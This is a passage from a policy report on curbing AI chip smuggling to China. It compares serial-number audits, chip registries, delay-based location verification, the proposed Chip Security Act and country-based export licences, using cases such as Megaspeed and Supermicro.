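If 5% of chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone. Larger diversions can be detected with fewer checks. Nvidia had at one point catalogued about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 reported chips, which left 37% unaccounted for. If those chips were missing, a random sample of ten from the full 136,000 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

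An auditor needs far less time for this than for a full count, but has to see the servers in person. If the buyer says a missing server is in a warehouse in another city, the auditor should go there the same day, before anyone can move a machine between sites. Unannounced repeat visits also matter. In the "William" case, the broker rented data-centre space only until Nvidia's inspection was over.

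At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. A list of the serial numbers found at each site would do more to settle the dispute than the general assurances Nvidia and Megaspeed have given.

Governments could also require cloud companies to keep lists of who rents their chips, who ultimately owns each tenant and how much computing power each tenant uses. These lists would help identify lawful-looking rentals, which an audit of servers cannot detect. Providers would have to verify ownership, since a tenant could give a false name. They might resist giving a foreign government the names of all their tenants, including hospitals and banks with no connection to China.

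A *chip registry* would make audits and customer lists more useful. Each entry would list a chip's model, serial number, owner and address, and the owner would update it after a sale or move. A buyer in Malaysia could check that a second-hand server had a clean history, and an official could see that one small company had resold servers in 41 batches. Owners could still lie, but a named owner would be responsible for a particular machine at a particular address.

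BIS would be the natural keeper of a chip registry because it can already demand American sellers' records. Nvidia already has serial numbers and the first buyer's name, but it earns money from the companies it would be reporting on, and its rivals would not want to give it their sales data. Malaysian customs officers need the records too, because they can stop a server at Kuala Lumpur airport. BIS could keep the full registry and let each government see only the entries for its own territory. Limiting access also makes sense because a complete list of the world's AI chips would be valuable to spies and thieves.

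### Checking a chip's location

US authorities have already hidden GPS trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Decoder. Dell told Reuters it was unaware of any such programme, and Supermicro pointed to its existing security measures. Trackers can lead investigators to a warehouse that appears in no paperwork, but investigators must first suspect the shipment. Smugglers also look for trackers, and in one case, according to court papers, a conspirator told an accomplice to check a shipment for them.

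*Location verification* would instead cover every chip of a given type. It needs no GPS and relies on the time a message takes to reach the chip and return:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret digital key in each chip at the factory and keeps a matching public key.
2. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
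4. The landmark server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that the reply came from that chip.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance to the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from recording a reply in advance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest distance = (delay − shortest signing time) × 200 ÷ 2

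Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign it. That leaves at most 8 milliseconds for the signal to travel both ways. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be at most 8 × 200 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away, so it is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is one and a half times as fast, the limit would be 1,200 kilometres.

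A slow reply is much less useful for locating a chip. For a reply that takes 40 milliseconds, the same formula gives a maximum distance of 3,800 kilometres, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and the delay may be due to a busy network. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The method is still too coarse for places near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, which changes the round trip by under 2 milliseconds, and Hong Kong borders Shenzhen.

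A smuggler could not fool the test by putting an ordinary relay in Johor, because the relay would have to pass the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the reply. The smuggler could fool it by copying the secret key out of the chip, since a computer in Johor could then reply in the chip's place. Chipmakers design such keys to be hard to extract, but one design flaw could expose the keys of a whole generation of chips.

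The easiest way to evade the test is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a secure building with no outside connection. Officials would have to visit the buyer to find out, but a list of chips that had stopped replying would help them choose whom to visit. In the Supermicro case, servers were allegedly sent to China in spring 2025. Monthly checks could have shown by June, two months before the company audited the buyer, that those servers were not replying.

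Location verification would not detect remote access. The chips in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would all reply from Malaysia, as they should.

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built its own version as optional software for customers. The Decoder explains that the software uses network delays to work out a chip's location. Huang testified a year later that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Honest data centres may well install such software, but smugglers have no reason to, so a voluntary tool mostly helps Nvidia rule out honest customers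 as suspects.

Nvidia's position on making the checks compulsory is harder to establish. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports them, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account. Given Nvidia's own product, "infeasible" is hard to defend for a rough check of which country a chip is in, though "untested" is a fairer objection to checking millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

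The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The size of that risk depends on the design, because an attacker could do less with software that only signs a number than with software that can shut a chip down. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would make a smuggled chip much less useful, but it might also let a hacker or an American official turn off a hospital's computers in another country.

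China has objected on similar grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint is not purely about security. But buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia may share the security concern, and some could buy from Huawei instead.

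The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, expects it to increase sales rather than reduce them. It argues that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were, and could concentrate its limited resources on smugglers. That is plausible for sales to a Malaysian company now waiting for a licence, provided BIS relaxes its other restrictions in return.

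### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking, though its versions differ on what would count. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the Senate version, which would require location verification for covered chips within 180 days. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned of diversion or tampering, or found a chip somewhere other than its licensed location.

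The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July 2025, is more flexible. It would accept location checks through a landmark server, regular audits at the buyer's site, or regular statements from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The commerce secretary could also approve other methods.

This flexibility would spare Microsoft from installing new software on chips it already controls. But it would also let a company comply through audits alone, and an audit like the one in the Supermicro case may come after the servers are gone. The law's effect on smuggling could therefore depend on how often the Commerce Department required audits and who carried them out.

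The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, relayed a report that senators would include the bill in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. It was still pending on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass at up to 65%. The Chip Security Act had not become law by 6 December.

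### How do these approaches compare with country licences?

| Approach | What it can catch | Main costs | Who bears them | If smugglers move to another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-based licences | Suspicious buyers in listed countries, before delivery | Delays, paperwork, stalled investment | Non-American buyers there; BIS | Stops working until BIS lists the new country |
| Stricter duties on sellers | Implausible buyers; false end users, if sellers check after delivery | Compliance staff, visits, lost sales | Chipmakers and server makers; customers through higher prices | Still works, but weakens with each resale |
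| Audits, customer lists and a registry | Missing servers, unrecorded resales, hidden tenants | Inspections, record-keeping, loss of confidentiality | Data centres, BIS and host governments | Records still apply; visits need the new government's consent |
| Location verification | Chips that go silent or cannot prove they are in the right region | Software, landmark servers, security risks | Chipmakers and data centres | Still works, but poorly near China's border |

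One clear advantage of country-based licences is that BIS can stop a sale before the chips leave Taiwan. Audits and location checks usually reveal a diversion afterwards, when the chips may already be in China, though they can still prevent the next delivery to the same buyer. That would have helped in the Supermicro case, where the buyer's orders continued over two years, but it helps much less against a front company that places one order and disappears.

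Licensing works only if officials make good decisions about which sales to approve. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military with the Commerce Department's approval, according to Appel's *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (2026). If the committee is right, neither audits nor location checks would have prevented those sales, because the chips went where the department allowed.

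BIS can already combine some of these approaches by attaching conditions to licences. It could approve a Malaysian company's servers quickly if the company registered every serial number, accepted surprise audits and installed location software. American buyers in the five added countries need no licence, so BIS would need a new rule to impose the same conditions on them.
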